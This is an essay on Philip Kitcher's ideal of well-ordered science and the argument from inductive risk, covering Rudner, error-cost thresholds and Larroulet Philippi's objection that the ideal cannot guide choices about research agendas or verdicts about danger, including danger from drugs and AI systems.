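# Kitcher's ideal of informed deliberation and the objection that it cannot guide real choices about risk

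## Error costs, and Kitcher's proposal for who should set them

The philosopher Philip Kitcher set out the ideal of well-ordered science in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and expanded it in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). Scientists and their funders constantly make choices that the facts alone do not settle, such as which problems to fund and how much evidence a result needs before anyone should rely on it. On Kitcher's view, they choose well when their choices match what an ideal group of deliberators would endorse, a group whose members know the relevant facts and take one another's wishes seriously. Much of the criticism of the ideal starts from the fact that no such group exists and Kitcher does not want anyone to convene one.

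The question of how much evidence is enough becomes pressing when somebody has to judge whether something is dangerous before the evidence is complete. A drug regulator has the results of a few trials, and a team that tests an AI system before release may have the results of a few weeks of experiments. Both can raise a false alarm about something harmless or miss a real danger. Postponing the verdict does not avoid the problem, since the drug or the system is either in use or out of use in the meantime, with consequences either way. Philosophers of science call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence *inductive risk*, and each kind of error has its own consequences.

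### Rudner's argument

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument from inductive risk a short and much-cited form, though he credited its substance to earlier writers, including the statistician Abraham Wald. He thought the usual arguments for values in science were too weak. These were that a society must value science in order to have any, that scientists choose which problems to work on, and that scientists have predilections like everyone else. Defenders of value-free science replied that the decision to have a science comes before science, that choosing a problem is not part of the method for solving it, and that a good scientist keeps predilections out of the laboratory as far as possible. Rudner wanted to show that the method itself involves a value judgment, so that these replies would not apply, and he argued that scientists make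 one when they accept a hypothesis.

1. Scientists, acting as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, acting as scientists, make value judgments.

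Rudner's conclusion concerns what an adequate account of scientific method must include. He did not claim to know whether working scientists consciously weigh ethics when they accept a result. He thought that was a question for the sociology and psychology of science, and that nobody could settle it by reflection alone.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which Rudner supports with two cases from industrial quality control. Before accepting the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, we would want a high degree of confidence, because a mistake could kill people. We would settle for much less confidence in the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also discussed the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who had to believe, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable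 chain reaction. He asked what probability they had required, why they had not required a higher one, and whether any of them had considered the question in this form.

Rudner found the same choice in ordinary statistics, where researchers commonly test hypotheses at the 5 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.3 per cent level of significance. According to the textbook he quotes, these figures have no rigid theoretical justification. A significance level is not the probability that a hypothesis is false, though Rudner's footnote comes close to treating the two as the same. The level limits how often a test will report an effect where there is none. Researchers who choose a level are deciding how often to tolerate that mistake, and tolerating it less often usually means missing more real effects, so the example still illustrates his point.

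One might object that a scientist need not accept any hypothesis. She can report that a hypothesis has a probability of, say, 0.95 and let officials or the public decide whether that is high enough. Rudner replies that reporting this probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which again requires a value judgment. This reply is too quick, because having a degree of confidence in something is not obviously the same as accepting a hypothesis about that confidence. If it were, the same would be true of one's confidence in that hypothesis, and so on without end.

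Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics that the argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She generalises Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, and repairs his reply about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. The form of a report matters because an adviser who has to write "likely" or "unlikely", or choose among five grades of confidence, will often find that her evidence is near a boundary, and she then has to consider which error would be worse.

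The objection matters less than it may seem to for a verdict of the kind described above. If an institution must eventually call a system dangerous or safe, somebody in it accepts one hypothesis or the other. If the scientist hands the probabilities to an official, the official makes the value judgment instead.

### The threshold

A little arithmetic makes the dependence on costs exact. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a system is dangerous. Let M be the cost of a missed danger and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose for the moment that correct verdicts cost nothing. Someone who judges the system safe is wrong with probability p, and so faces an expected cost of pM. Someone who judges it dangerous is wrong with probability 1 − p, and faces an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Judging it dangerous is therefore the cheaper course when

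(1 − p)F < pM.

Divide both sides by F and write r for M/F. The condition becomes 1 − p < pr, which rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + r).

Here r is the *error-cost ratio*, the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a false alarm. The *threshold*, 1/(1 + r), is the probability of danger above which one should judge the system dangerous.

If the two errors are equally bad, r = 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so one judges the system dangerous when it is more likely than not to be so. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, r = 99 and the threshold falls to 0.01. An evaluator who is 98 per cent sure that a system is harmless should then still call it dangerous. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the verdict "safe" has an expected loss of 0.02 × 99, or 1.98, against 0.98 for the verdict "dangerous". Likewise, with r = 99, one should accept that Rudner's drug is free of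 a lethal dose only when the probability of that exceeds 0.99.

The assumption that correct verdicts cost nothing is rarely true, since withdrawing a dangerous drug costs its maker a great deal and may leave some patients untreated. But the formula still holds if M and F stand for the extra cost of the wrong verdict over the right one, M when the system is dangerous and F when it is harmless. The formula also requires two assumptions that are harder to drop: that deaths and lost benefits can be measured on a common scale, and that the person deciding cares about expected cost.

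One can also work backwards from a threshold t to the error-cost ratio it implies, which is (1 − t)/t. An agency that acts whenever the probability of danger passes 0.05 therefore behaves as if a missed danger were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anybody there has thought about the figure. This worried Rudner, who complained that scientists who ignore their value decisions still make them, only "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

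Suppose that two evaluators study the same test results and agree that p is 0.05. One uses r = 9, which gives a threshold of 0.1, and judges the system safe. The other uses r = 99, which gives a threshold of 0.01, and judges it dangerous. Neither has misread the data. Further tests might push p close enough to 0 or 1 for them to agree on the verdict, but re-examining the evidence they have will not resolve their disagreement. Facts do bear on r. Engineers can estimate how many people a failure would injure, and economists can estimate what a needless delay would cost. But their data do not determine how to weigh the injuries against the delay, particularly when different people would bear them.

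So someone has to set r. Scientists could use their own values, their employers', or the government's. Rudner proposed a "science of ethics" to establish which value decisions scientists ought to make, but he did not expect it to be well under way for many generations. Kitcher's proposal is quite different, although he did not at first offer it as an answer to this question.

### From raw preferences to a research agenda

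In *Organizing Inquiry*, the ninth chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher asks what collective good scientific inquiry should promote, which is a wider question than Rudner's. He starts from individual preferences and takes democratic ideals for granted as the framework for combining them. The alternative, which he calls objectivism, holds that some ends are worth pursuing whatever people want, and that there is an objectively right way of trading them against one another. Kitcher sets this view aside without claiming to refute it. He does not see how to separate what is good for a person from that person's own reflective preferences, or how to add up the welfare of many people as objectivism requires.

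The simplest way to combine citizens' preferences would be to count votes. Under what Kitcher calls *vulgar democracy*, scientists should pursue a project if and only if a majority of citizens would favour it. This standard doesn't require an actual vote, since a committee could meet it by accurately predicting how people would vote. Kitcher objects to it because people's preferences often rest on impulse or ignorance, and so diverge from what would be good for them. He fears a *tyranny of the ignorant*, in which voters dismiss important scientific questions because they do not see why the questions matter, short-term benefits crowd out everything else, and the money goes to a few fashionable topics.

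Kitcher also objects to leaving the decision to experts. In *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, Dale Jamieson places Kitcher's well-ordered science midway between vulgar democracy and an elitism in which the scientific establishment or its funders decide. According to the review in American Scientist, Kitcher thinks scientists and their funders already make these decisions together. He worries that this arrangement neglects some people's interests. Politicians have little reason to court a small group scattered across many districts, and companies have little reason to serve such a group when a technology has high start-up costs.

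Such neglect can also perpetuate itself. Kitcher's example, which he admits is controversial, is the contraceptive pill. Suppose that before the research began, men would have preferred a pill for women and women a pill for men, and that the people who set the agenda ignored what most women wanted. The female pill then gets a head start. Years later, a male pill would still be more expensive or have worse side effects, so women who would choose it on equal terms may keep choosing the female pill, and anyone who looks only at their choices will see no demand for an alternative.

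Kitcher illustrates his alternative with a family who want to spend a free evening together. They begin with different proposals, then tell one another what they would like, how much and why. As they talk, they learn more about the options and about how the others feel. Nobody wants to press a plan that somebody else would find really unattractive, and they end with one that they would not have reached by voting at the start. Well-ordered science is this conversation on a much larger scale. The important difference is that citizens know far less about the options than the family does.

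The deliberators, who arrive with raw preferences, therefore begin by learning what each line of research might achieve and why anyone thinks it important, whether for practical purposes or for understanding. They then work out how the possible lines of research bear on goals they already had. Someone who wants fewer children to die of a certain disease, and who had favoured the treatment in the headlines, may find that duller work on sanitation or cell biology would serve that goal better. Each deliberator ends up with a list of outcomes that he or she would like science to promote, with some measure of how strongly he or she wants each one. Kitcher calls these *tutored* preferences, meaning the preferences people would have after learning the relevant facts from those who know them.

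Next, the deliberators exchange these lists and explain them. Kitcher assumes that each respects the others' preferences and aims at a common list in which nobody's wishes are substantially underrepresented. They understand that they will have to deal with one another for a long time, and that people in very different circumstances cannot be expected to give up what they want for the sake of everyone else. Their preferences, which had already changed in response to facts about research, therefore change again in response to other people's needs.

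Then the deliberators try to agree. If they all draw up the same list, with the same weight on each outcome, that list expresses their collective preferences. Kitcher does not count on this, so he provides a series of fallbacks. Each deliberator may favour a different list and yet accept several lists as fair. If there is exactly one list that everyone accepts as fair, they adopt it. For example, if Anna accepts lists A and B, Boris accepts B and C, and Clara accepts only B, they adopt B even if Anna and Boris prefer other lists. If there are several lists that everyone accepts as fair, they vote among those. If there are none, they vote among all the lists that anyone accepts as fair. Kitcher concedes in a footnote that such procedures can produce odd results, as the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in a theorem about combining individual rankings, but he hopes this happens only in far-fetched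 cases.

The deliberators now know what they want from science but not which projects are likely to deliver it, so they turn to experts. Kitcher supposes that they can identify the right ones by following chains of deference. The public defers to scientists in general, scientists defer to the specialists in a field, and those specialists defer to a still smaller group on the particular question. Anyone with a personal stake in the project must stand aside. Where the experts disagree, or can give only a range of probabilities, the deliberators receive a full record of who thinks what and how much support each group of experts has among people who know its past performance. A disinterested arbitrator then combines the probabilities with the collective list and works out how to distribute each possible budget so that it does most to bring about what the deliberators want. In the simplest case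 this means maximising expected utility. Finally the deliberators choose a budget and an agenda, again by majority vote if they cannot agree.

This division of labour has the same structure as the threshold calculation. Experts supply the probabilities, the deliberators supply the values, and the arbitrator multiplies the two. For a verdict about danger, experts would estimate p and the deliberators would settle r. But in 2001 Kitcher applied the scheme to the distribution of research funds.

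He also gave the deliberators a say over the moral limits on research and over the use of its results. He assumes that the limits always derive from someone's rights, so disagreement will be about who has rights, as with animals or fetuses, and which rights an investigator may ever suspend. The deliberators seek consensus. If they cannot reach it, they look for a position that all accept as a fair representation of their different views, and if that fails, they take a majority vote. A minority that loses the vote keeps some influence, because the others may put a lower value on an outcome that researchers could reach only by methods the minority thinks impermissible, or may pay extra for a method that everyone can accept. To decide how results are used, the deliberators repeat the original procedure, drawing on what scientists have learned in the meantime.

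On this account, a society's science is perfectly well-ordered when its institutions invariably lead to the agenda and applications that such deliberators would choose, and to the most efficient research that their moral limits allow. Kitcher says explicitly that nobody has to hold the discussions. He writes that imitating them across a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", since real people bargain imperfectly and bargaining uses resources. The task is to find institutions that give roughly the right results, by whatever means. When critics later asked how anyone could do that, he answered that an ideal is distinct from the means of reaching it.

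Kitcher's discussion of the Human Genome Project shows why the word "invariably" matters in this definition. The project's champions told the United States Congress that medical breakthroughs were likely, and Congress funded it. Kitcher thinks it quite possible that tutored citizens would also have funded it, but because it promised much better tools for basic biology, with medical benefits that might take a very long time to arrive. In that case the agenda was the right one, but Congress reached it by an unreliable route. That route also caused harm. Scientists came under pressure to produce quick cures, and few people considered the nearer prospect of genetic tests whose results doctors could do little about. Kitcher calls this the problem of false consciousness and says it has no place in well-ordered science.

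None of this covers standards of evidence. Kitcher remarks in *Organizing Inquiry* that scientists risk error in the hope of gaining information, and that there is no general rate at which to trade the importance of a claim against the chance that it is true. That is close to Rudner's point. But Kitcher's deliberators decide only which research to pursue, within which moral limits, and what to do with the results. They have no say in how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim. In his 2001 account of the ideal, then, Kitcher at most hints at who should set r.

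### Standards of evidence in the 2011 version

Ten years later, in *Science in a Democratic Society*, Kitcher addressed a different problem. Matthew Brown's review describes it as the erosion of scientific authority, visible in the American campaign against Darwin, European opposition to genetically modified organisms and the worldwide dispute over climate science. These disputes are about what to believe, so a theory that covered only research funding would be of little help with them. Kitcher now uses Rudner's argument openly, although Brown notes that he deals rather briefly with the standard criticisms of it.

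He also rules out Rudner's remedy. On matters of fact the public should defer to scientists where they have earned it, but on matters of value there is nobody to defer to. Ethics, he writes in a passage that Jung, Kaiser and Seide (2013), in *Well-Ordered Philosophy?*, quote, is "a social technology, one for which there are no experts". What people have in place of experts is conversation. Kitcher accordingly proposes a general standard for ethical conclusions, *ideal endorsement*. As Brown reports it, people should accept an ethical conclusion if and only if an ideal conversation would endorse it, where the conversation

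- includes all human beings, present and future, and perhaps sentient animals as well;
- takes place under conditions of perfect mutual engagement;
- aims at a serious equality of opportunity for everyone to have a worthwhile life.

This conversation includes many more people than Kitcher first proposed. In 2001 he limited it to citizens of the society that pays for the research, and required them only to learn about the needs of outsiders and to consider later generations. Deliberation among people who share no democratic ideals seemed hopeless to him. Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, restates the enlarged ideal and calls it "internationalist and cosmopolitan". He says it would be hard to argue for neglecting the needs of people in poor countries in a forum where those people had representatives.

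The change affects error costs. Suppose a false alarm about some system would do one unit of harm to the citizens of the country that built it, while a missed danger would do 9 units of harm to them and 90 to everyone else combined. If only the citizens count, r is 9 and the threshold is 0.1, but if everyone counts, r is 99 and the threshold is 0.01. Citizens who took outsiders into account without giving them a vote, as in the 2001 version, might set a threshold anywhere between the two.

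*Mutual engagement* is Kitcher's name for the attitude he earlier illustrated with the family, in which each deliberator understands what the others want and tries to give it weight. His 2013 essay states the requirement strongly: each participant must seek an outcome in which every other participant can realise his or her prospects as far as possible. Jung and colleagues take the condition to mean that the majority does not sacrifice the interests of minorities to its own. Mutual engagement protects the procedure from voters who know how a choice would affect others but do not care, while tutoring protects it from voters who do not know what is possible or how it would affect others. *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi 2019) discusses a passage in which Kitcher describes tutoring as a cognitive restriction and mutual engagement as an affective one.

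The deliberation proceeds much as it did in Kitcher's 2001 version. The deliberators learn the state of research, compare and revise their preferences, and then assess consequences with the help of expert witnesses. If the experts' forecasts conflict, the deliberators hear all of them, along with the grounds for each and the forecasters' track records. The role of scientific significance has changed. Brown points out that in the 2001 version scientists could determine which questions were significant and bring their answer to the deliberation, whereas in the 2011 version a question counts as significant because the deliberators would single it out.

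*Well-ordered certification* is the addition that bears most directly on inductive risk. A community of researchers certifies a claim when it admits the claim to public knowledge, through peer review and whatever else in practice leads others to rely on it. Brown observes that Kitcher, by looking at this social process, partly avoids the older dispute over whether values can enter into the logical relation between evidence and hypothesis. Kitcher holds that the community must determine that the claim is *true enough* and *significant enough*. Whether it is true enough depends on how close it comes to the truth and how likely the procedure behind it was to produce truth. For Rudner's reasons, nobody can set either standard without judging how bad a mistake would be. Certification is well-ordered when those value judgments would pass the test of ideal endorsement.

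Kitcher's wording in the 2013 essay supports this reading. He says science should give answers that are true enough for the purposes of the people to whom the questions matter. When his ideal deliberators plan research, they consider how close to the truth and how reliable an answer must be. An estimate of a chemical's toxicity that is right to within a factor of ten might be true enough for someone deciding whether to keep it out of drinking water, but useless to a doctor who wants to prescribe it.

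Kitcher does not mention an error-cost ratio in these passages. The 2013 essay treats reliability as a budgeting question, because money spent on making one answer more reliable could have opened up another line of research. That question is about how much evidence to gather, whereas Rudner asked how much is enough for a verdict once scientists have gathered it. But the first question leads quickly to the second, because a test for danger has no single degree of reliability. The people who run it can nearly always adjust it to miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, or the reverse. Deliberators who want a test that is reliable enough will therefore have to fix r by saying which errors they would rather live with, and by how much.

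Kitcher also explains how someone's standards of evidence might fail the test. He distinguishes three kinds of values. Broad values are people's ultimate goals and their moral and political commitments, cognitive values concern the kinds of knowledge they seek, and probative values concern the particular problems they want solved and what would count as a solution. Each kind can create pressure to revise the others. In his view, opponents of Darwin have a principled way of rejecting the evidential standards of mainstream biology, so purely scientific criticism of them will not be enough. As Brown reports the argument, their deeper fault is a broad scheme of values that could not survive a conversation among mutually engaged people. Brown suggests that one could argue similarly against industry partisans who deny climate change. An error-cost ratio would presumably belong among the probative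 values. A manufacturer who sets a low ratio because other people would bear the harm would have trouble defending it to those people under conditions of mutual engagement, even though the choice is not a statistical mistake.

Certification can meet this standard and still fail to persuade anyone, so Kitcher also requires *ideal transparency*, meaning that members of the public should be able to understand how researchers reach their results well enough to trust them. The threshold formula shows how easily trust could break down without it. Suppose an agency uses r = 99 and announces that a system is dangerous whenever p exceeds 0.01. Of the systems it calls dangerous at a probability of 0.02, 98 in every 100 will turn out to be harmless. People who know and accept the ratio will see these false alarms as a consequence of caution, but those who took "dangerous" to mean "probably dangerous"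 will conclude after a few dozen of them that the agency is incompetent or dishonest.

Critics have given less attention than one might expect to the extension of the ideal beyond the choice of research. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, disputes Kitcher's account of what the goals of inquiry should be and how society should distribute resources between lines of research. Larroulet Philippi also restricts his case to the research agenda. He lists Helen Longino, Heather Douglas and Manuela Fernández Pinto as having found the ideal too remote to guide policy, and presents them as critics of its use for setting agendas. Most of the objections that follow therefore concern the ideal as Kitcher first proposed it, as an account of which research to pursue.

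Objections to Kitcher's ideal as a way of setting research agendas may not carry over to standards of evidence. An agenda lists every project that deserves support and the amount of money each should get. Kitcher thinks parts of it are already obvious, for instance that medical research should give the diseases of the poor a fair share of attention, but the whole list is enormous. For a verdict about danger, the deliberators need to supply only one ratio, which compares the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a missed danger. An objection based on the length of the list may lose some of its force here, although the ratio depends on the wishes of just as many people, many of whom have not yet been born.

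## Whether anyone can know what the deliberators would decide

A critic who calls Kitcher's ideal unrealizable may mean that nobody could hold the deliberation he describes, that holding an imitation of it would be costly or harmful, or that nobody can know what its result would be. The last problem would be the most serious, because a society could follow the result of a deliberation that never took place if somebody could work out that result some other way. If nobody could, a society might fund the right research without being able to tell that it had.

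Kitcher accepts that the deliberation could never be held. Larroulet Philippi quotes him as writing in 2011 that "any actual conversation of this type is impossible". People not yet born cannot attend, and nobody could teach everyone else what every line of research might achieve. The 2001 version had fewer participants but was hardly more practical, since Kitcher imagined deliberators who decide instantly. In case every real expert on a project has a stake in it, he also supposed ideal experts who know as much as the real ones but have no stake.

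Kitcher also accepts that trying to imitate the ideal deliberation across a whole population would be costly and would probably turn out badly. He is more hopeful about a smaller version that he calls *enlightened democracy*, in which a group of decision-makers learns the relevant science from experts and hears from every perspective that is fairly common in the society. Sceptics think that preparing such a group would either take impossibly long or be too brief to change what people want, in which case the group would decide much as an uninformed majority would. Kitcher considers this the most powerful argument for leaving the decisions to an elite. He says the best reply would be to specify a mechanism and show that it gives better results. In 2001 he thought the mathematics for this was easy but the sociological information did not exist, so he claimed only that nobody should reject the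 idea before trying it.

### An ideal and the means of reaching it

Longino (2002), in *Science and the Common Good*, reviewed Kitcher's first book on the subject and largely welcomed it. She described well-ordered science as inquiry whose agenda and applications, but not its methods, are under public control guided by democratic deliberation. This description raises the questions of who would exercise that control and how much of science they could reach. Near the end, she pointed out that private money pays for a growing share of research, and asked on what grounds "privatized research could be brought under the umbrella of well-orderedness".

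In *Reply to Helen Longino*, Kitcher (2002) calls this question "somewhat peculiar". He distinguishes well-ordered science, an ideal at which science aims, from a procedure for working towards it. He thinks Longino sees this distinction but says other readers have often missed it. Working out how to approach the ideal would take a large body of empirical knowledge that he says he lacks, and he invites social scientists to help supply it. He thinks anyone committed to the ideal should strenuously resist privatization instead of trying to accommodate it, because markets respond to the raw preferences of the rich and powerful. In medicine, he notes, diseases that make up nine tenths of the burden receive a tenth of the world's research resources, and reducing obesity and halting hair loss attract more investment than a vaccine for tuberculosis. He considers it a strength of the ideal that it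 condemns this allocation.

A government can use the reply to decide which trend to oppose, but the reply is less useful to a public funder who cannot reverse the trend. Manuela Fernández Pinto addresses this difficulty in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science* (2015), which Larroulet Philippi presents as developing Longino's criticism in more detail. She argues that the ideal has limited use as a guide to commercial science because Kitcher did not adequately consider how much the organisation of research has changed in recent decades.

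A funder who copies the ideal research agenda may do worse than one who departs from it. Suppose ideal deliberators would divide 90 units of medical research money equally between the diseases of the rich and those of the poor, with 45 for each. Companies control 60 units and spend all of them on the diseases of the rich. If the public funder divides its own 30 units equally, the totals are 75 for the rich and 15 for the poor. If it spends everything on the diseases of the poor, the totals are 60 and 30, which is closer to the ideal. Kitcher can answer that the funder knows what to do only because it knows the ideal division of the total, and that the ideal was never meant to determine how to get there.

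According to Larroulet Philippi, Heather Douglas found the ideal too remote and, in her 2013 review of Kitcher's later book, also questioned whether consent that people would give in imaginary circumstances has any moral weight. This second worry would remain even if somebody could predict the deliberators' decision perfectly.

Kitcher repeated his distinction in 2011. He conceded that an ideal is meaningful only if we can envisage a path that might lead towards it, but argued that we need an ideal in any case, because without some idea of where we want to go, attempts to improve on the status quo would be "leaps in the dark". The economist Amartya Sen denies that we need a picture of perfection to recognise an improvement. Even if Kitcher is right that we need an ideal, his defence rests on the assumption that we can learn from it where we want to go and have only to find the route. Larroulet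 Philippi attacks this assumption.

### Larroulet Philippi's argument

He first distinguishes two kinds of ideal. An *ideal-answer* is itself the answer to a question about what we ought to do or bring about. John Rawls's principles of justice, for example, answer the question of what a just society looks like. Rawls derived them from an imaginary choice, but one could defend them on other grounds, and nobody who has the principles needs to repeat the choice. An *ideal-procedure* is a way of arriving at an answer. Suppose we say that whoever wins free and fair elections, with one vote for each adult, should govern. To find out who that is, we have to hold an election that comes as close as possible to the ideal, and the winner's claim to office depends on how well we ran it.

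With this distinction in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. As a standard for the research agenda, well-ordered science is an ideal-answer. Science should match the list of projects that the deliberators would choose, and need not copy their way of choosing.
2. An ideal-answer can guide people only if they can identify the answer.
3. Nobody can infer which list the deliberators would choose.
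4. Nobody can estimate it with confidence from the decisions of mini-publics, which are small, roughly representative groups of citizens who learn about an issue, deliberate and report or vote.
5. So well-ordered science cannot guide the choice of a research agenda.

Kitcher's distinction between ideals and means does not answer this argument, because the argument is not about missing means. If the argument is sound, the ideal gives us no identifiable agenda to compare with our current one.

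Kitcher's texts support the first premise well. In 2001 he required only that institutions lead to the investigations that ideal deliberators would choose. The 2011 definition, as Jung and colleagues quote it, also depends on what "would be endorsed by an ideal conversation". Some passages of the 2011 book seem to recommend a procedure, but Larroulet Philippi finds them only where Kitcher discusses simpler matters, such as rules for experiments on animals. He adds that Kitcher claims to know some of the deliberators' conclusions about research, which makes sense only if the conclusions are what matters.

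He supports the third premise by comparing Kitcher's task with Rawls's. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides from them who they are and what position they will occupy. Rawls also assumed that they each look after their own interests and all want the same basic goods, so they have no differences of preference to reconcile. They choose from a short list of principles. These simplifications let a philosopher treat the choice as a problem in decision theory and try to solve it alone. Even so, philosophers still disagree about whether Rawls solved it correctly. Johan Gustafsson argued in a 2018 article that people behind the veil would not choose Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only where they benefit the worst off.

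Kitcher makes none of these simplifications. His deliberators represent everyone, present and future, with all their differences. They also have to produce a complete agenda. With twenty projects and three possible levels of funding for each, there are about 3.5 billion agendas, including those that exceed the budget. Larroulet Philippi thinks that Kitcher's discussion of single decisions, such as whether to fund the Human Genome Project, makes the task look easier than it is. Kitcher admits that it is often hard to predict what the deliberators would decide.

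One shortcut is to predict which principles the deliberators would adopt and apply them to the projects. Kitcher does this for medicine, where he thinks they would match research on each disease to the suffering it causes. Larroulet Philippi doubts that they would adopt this principle, and he objects that even if they did, it wouldn't extend beyond medicine. Suffering may be a common measure for comparing research on malaria with research on diabetes, but it doesn't help us compare medicine with education or cosmology. Kitcher can't use well-being as the common measure either, because he takes a person's well-being to depend on that person's own reflective preferences, and we don't know everyone's reflective preferences.

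Kitcher's reason for turning to a procedure makes prediction look even harder. In *What Kinds of Science Should Be Done?*, he writes that it would be "the height of arrogance" for any individual, however wise, to claim to supply the objective ranking of science's many ends, because each of us has only a partial perspective on human interests. Predicting a group's ranking is different from supplying one's own, just as pollsters can predict elections without knowing which party ought to win. But pollsters can compare their earlier forecasts with the results, whereas nobody has ever observed an ideal deliberation. A forecaster would have no record to learn from and would have to reconstruct the full range of perspectives, which Kitcher thinks no individual has.

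Keren reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of democracy. One argument for democratic decisions is that they tend to pick the best policy, and Condorcet's jury theorem describes conditions under which this is true. If voters choose between two options, each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. With 1,001 such voters, each right with probability 0.6, the majority will almost never be wrong. Even if we stipulate that a hypothetical vote satisfies these conditions, Keren points out, this gives us no reason to guide institutions by it, because we are not very good at predicting which policy it would pick. If we were, he adds, we would have a powerful argument against real elections, since we could get the benefits of voting without its familiar shortcomings.

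The remaining option is to run an experiment by gathering a group of citizens, tutoring them, encouraging them to consider one another's wishes, and treating their decision as evidence of what ideal deliberators would decide. Using a mini-public in this way does not turn the ideal into an ideal-procedure, because the group's decision matters only as a forecast. Larroulet Philippi objects that the forecast is reliable only if the experiment reproduces Kitcher's conditions to a reasonable degree, and he argues that it cannot do so in two respects. First, a real group cannot represent every interest that the agenda affects. Following the political theorist Robert Goodin, he argues that where the decisions on offer could affect anyone's interests, everyone's interests are at stake. Second, a real group cannot be tutored in every line of research or achieve full mutual engagement, which seems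 to him harder still.

The weakest part of the argument is its second premise, at least if "identify" means knowing the whole answer. Kitcher describes how his family's dog escaped from the yard a few hours before sunset, when coyotes become active. The four people searching had two likely routes to cover. They could not calculate the best plan, but they knew that staying together would be a bad one, and they avoided it. Kitcher reasons similarly about research policy. He answers the charge that well-ordered science would permit anything by listing things it would exclude, such as research that greatly benefits one part of society while harming others.

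The dog story is of limited help to Kitcher because the family knew what they were looking for and lacked only the best way to find it, whereas Larroulet Philippi's complaint is that we do not know what the deliberators want. Kitcher's example from genetics serves him better. Some people supported mapping the human genome because prenatal tests could prevent the births of children whose lives would be of very low quality. Kitcher replies that the same goal supports removing lead from the homes of American children, about a million of whom were living with toxic levels of it when he wrote. We can suspect, without knowing the deliberators' complete agenda, that they would not accept the goal for one purpose and ignore it for the other.

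Such examples give partial guidance, but only where an agenda has a glaring fault. A committee dividing money between cell biology and astronomy will often find several ways to split the money that have no such fault, and Kitcher gives it no way to tell which of them the deliberators would prefer. The argument succeeds as an objection to using the ideal for decisions of this kind.

### From an agenda to a threshold

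Keren says in a footnote that an argument like his would seem to apply to decisions about which theories to accept, but he does not develop the point. The argument that no one can know what the deliberators would decide applies only partly to judgments about danger.

To reach a particular verdict, we need not know the deliberators' error-cost ratio r exactly. The condition for judging a system dangerous, p > 1/(1 + r), rearranges to

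r > (1 − p)/p.

If the probability of danger is 0.2, the right-hand side is 4, so we have to ask whether ideal deliberators would regard a missed danger as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If we can answer that with confidence, we know which verdict the deliberators would endorse, even if we have no idea whether their ratio is 10 or 1,000.

A rough estimate of r is also enough to classify many systems. Suppose we are confident only that the deliberators would choose a ratio between 9 and 99, so that the threshold lies between 0.01 and 0.1. A system with a 0.3 probability of being dangerous counts as dangerous on every ratio in that range, and one with a probability of 0.001 counts as safe. Our ignorance matters only for systems whose probability of danger falls between 0.01 and 0.1. The second premise is therefore considerably weaker for thresholds, since the deliberators' answer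 can guide us even if we can identify it only to within a factor of eleven.

The third premise also weakens, though by less. Setting an agenda was hard partly because it required comparing unlike goods, and Kitcher says that satisfying curiosity and improving human welfare are especially hard to measure on a common scale. Judging how bad different errors would be mostly means comparing one effect on welfare with another, such as the injuries from a dangerous drug and the illness that a harmless one would have cured. There is still no agreed scale for weighing them, but the comparison is narrower. An institution that deals with many kinds of danger will need many ratios, but it can usually consider them separately, whereas projects on an agenda compete for the same money, so a mistake about one distorts the support for others.

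But a shorter answer need not be easier to predict if it depends on as many people. Goodin's point has less force for a drug that treats a rare disease, because few people stand to gain or lose from the verdict. It has much the same force for an AI system used worldwide. Suppose a false alarm about such a system would do 1 unit of harm, and a missed danger would do 99 units to people now alive. Suppose also that ideal deliberators who spoke for later generations might count the harm to those generations as anything from 0 to 9,900 units. Then r could be anywhere from 99 to 9,999, and the threshold anywhere from 0.01 to 0.0001. A system with a 0.001 probability of being dangerous would count as safe under the highest threshold and dangerous under the lowest, so we cannot give the verdict even though the deliberators' whole answer is one number.

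In 2001 Kitcher left open whether each citizen has an ideal representative or whether people with similar perspectives can share one. On a question about errors, the relevant perspectives may be fairly few, such as those of people who would suffer from a missed danger, people who would lose from a false alarm, and people exposed to both. Sharing representatives would then make it easier to list the considerations the deliberators would hear, but it would not show how they would weigh them, since two people who face the same danger may differ greatly in how much risk they will accept.

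Mini-publics also look more useful for setting a threshold than for setting an agenda. To choose a ratio, participants need to understand the two kinds of error and who would bear the consequences, which takes much less learning than a wide knowledge of all the sciences. The limits of what ordinary people can learn therefore give the fourth premise much less support here. But the premise still has other support, because people from later centuries cannot take part and no organiser can make the participants care about one another's wishes as much as Kitcher requires. If the participants settled on a ratio of 50, we could not check whether ideal deliberators would have chosen 50 or even something close to it.

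The first premise depends most on how we read Kitcher. His account of certification asks what an ideal conversation would endorse, which suggests that the correct threshold, like the correct agenda, is the answer such a conversation would reach. Yet Larroulet Philippi grants that Kitcher seems to favour a procedure for some simpler questions, and setting one ratio is more like making a rule about animal experiments than planning the whole of science. Kitcher showed signs of the same attitude in 2001, when he wrote that oversight of experiments on human subjects deliberately involves people with varied perspectives, and that forums for debating research on animals and embryonic tissue are plainly meant to approximate the deliberation he describes.

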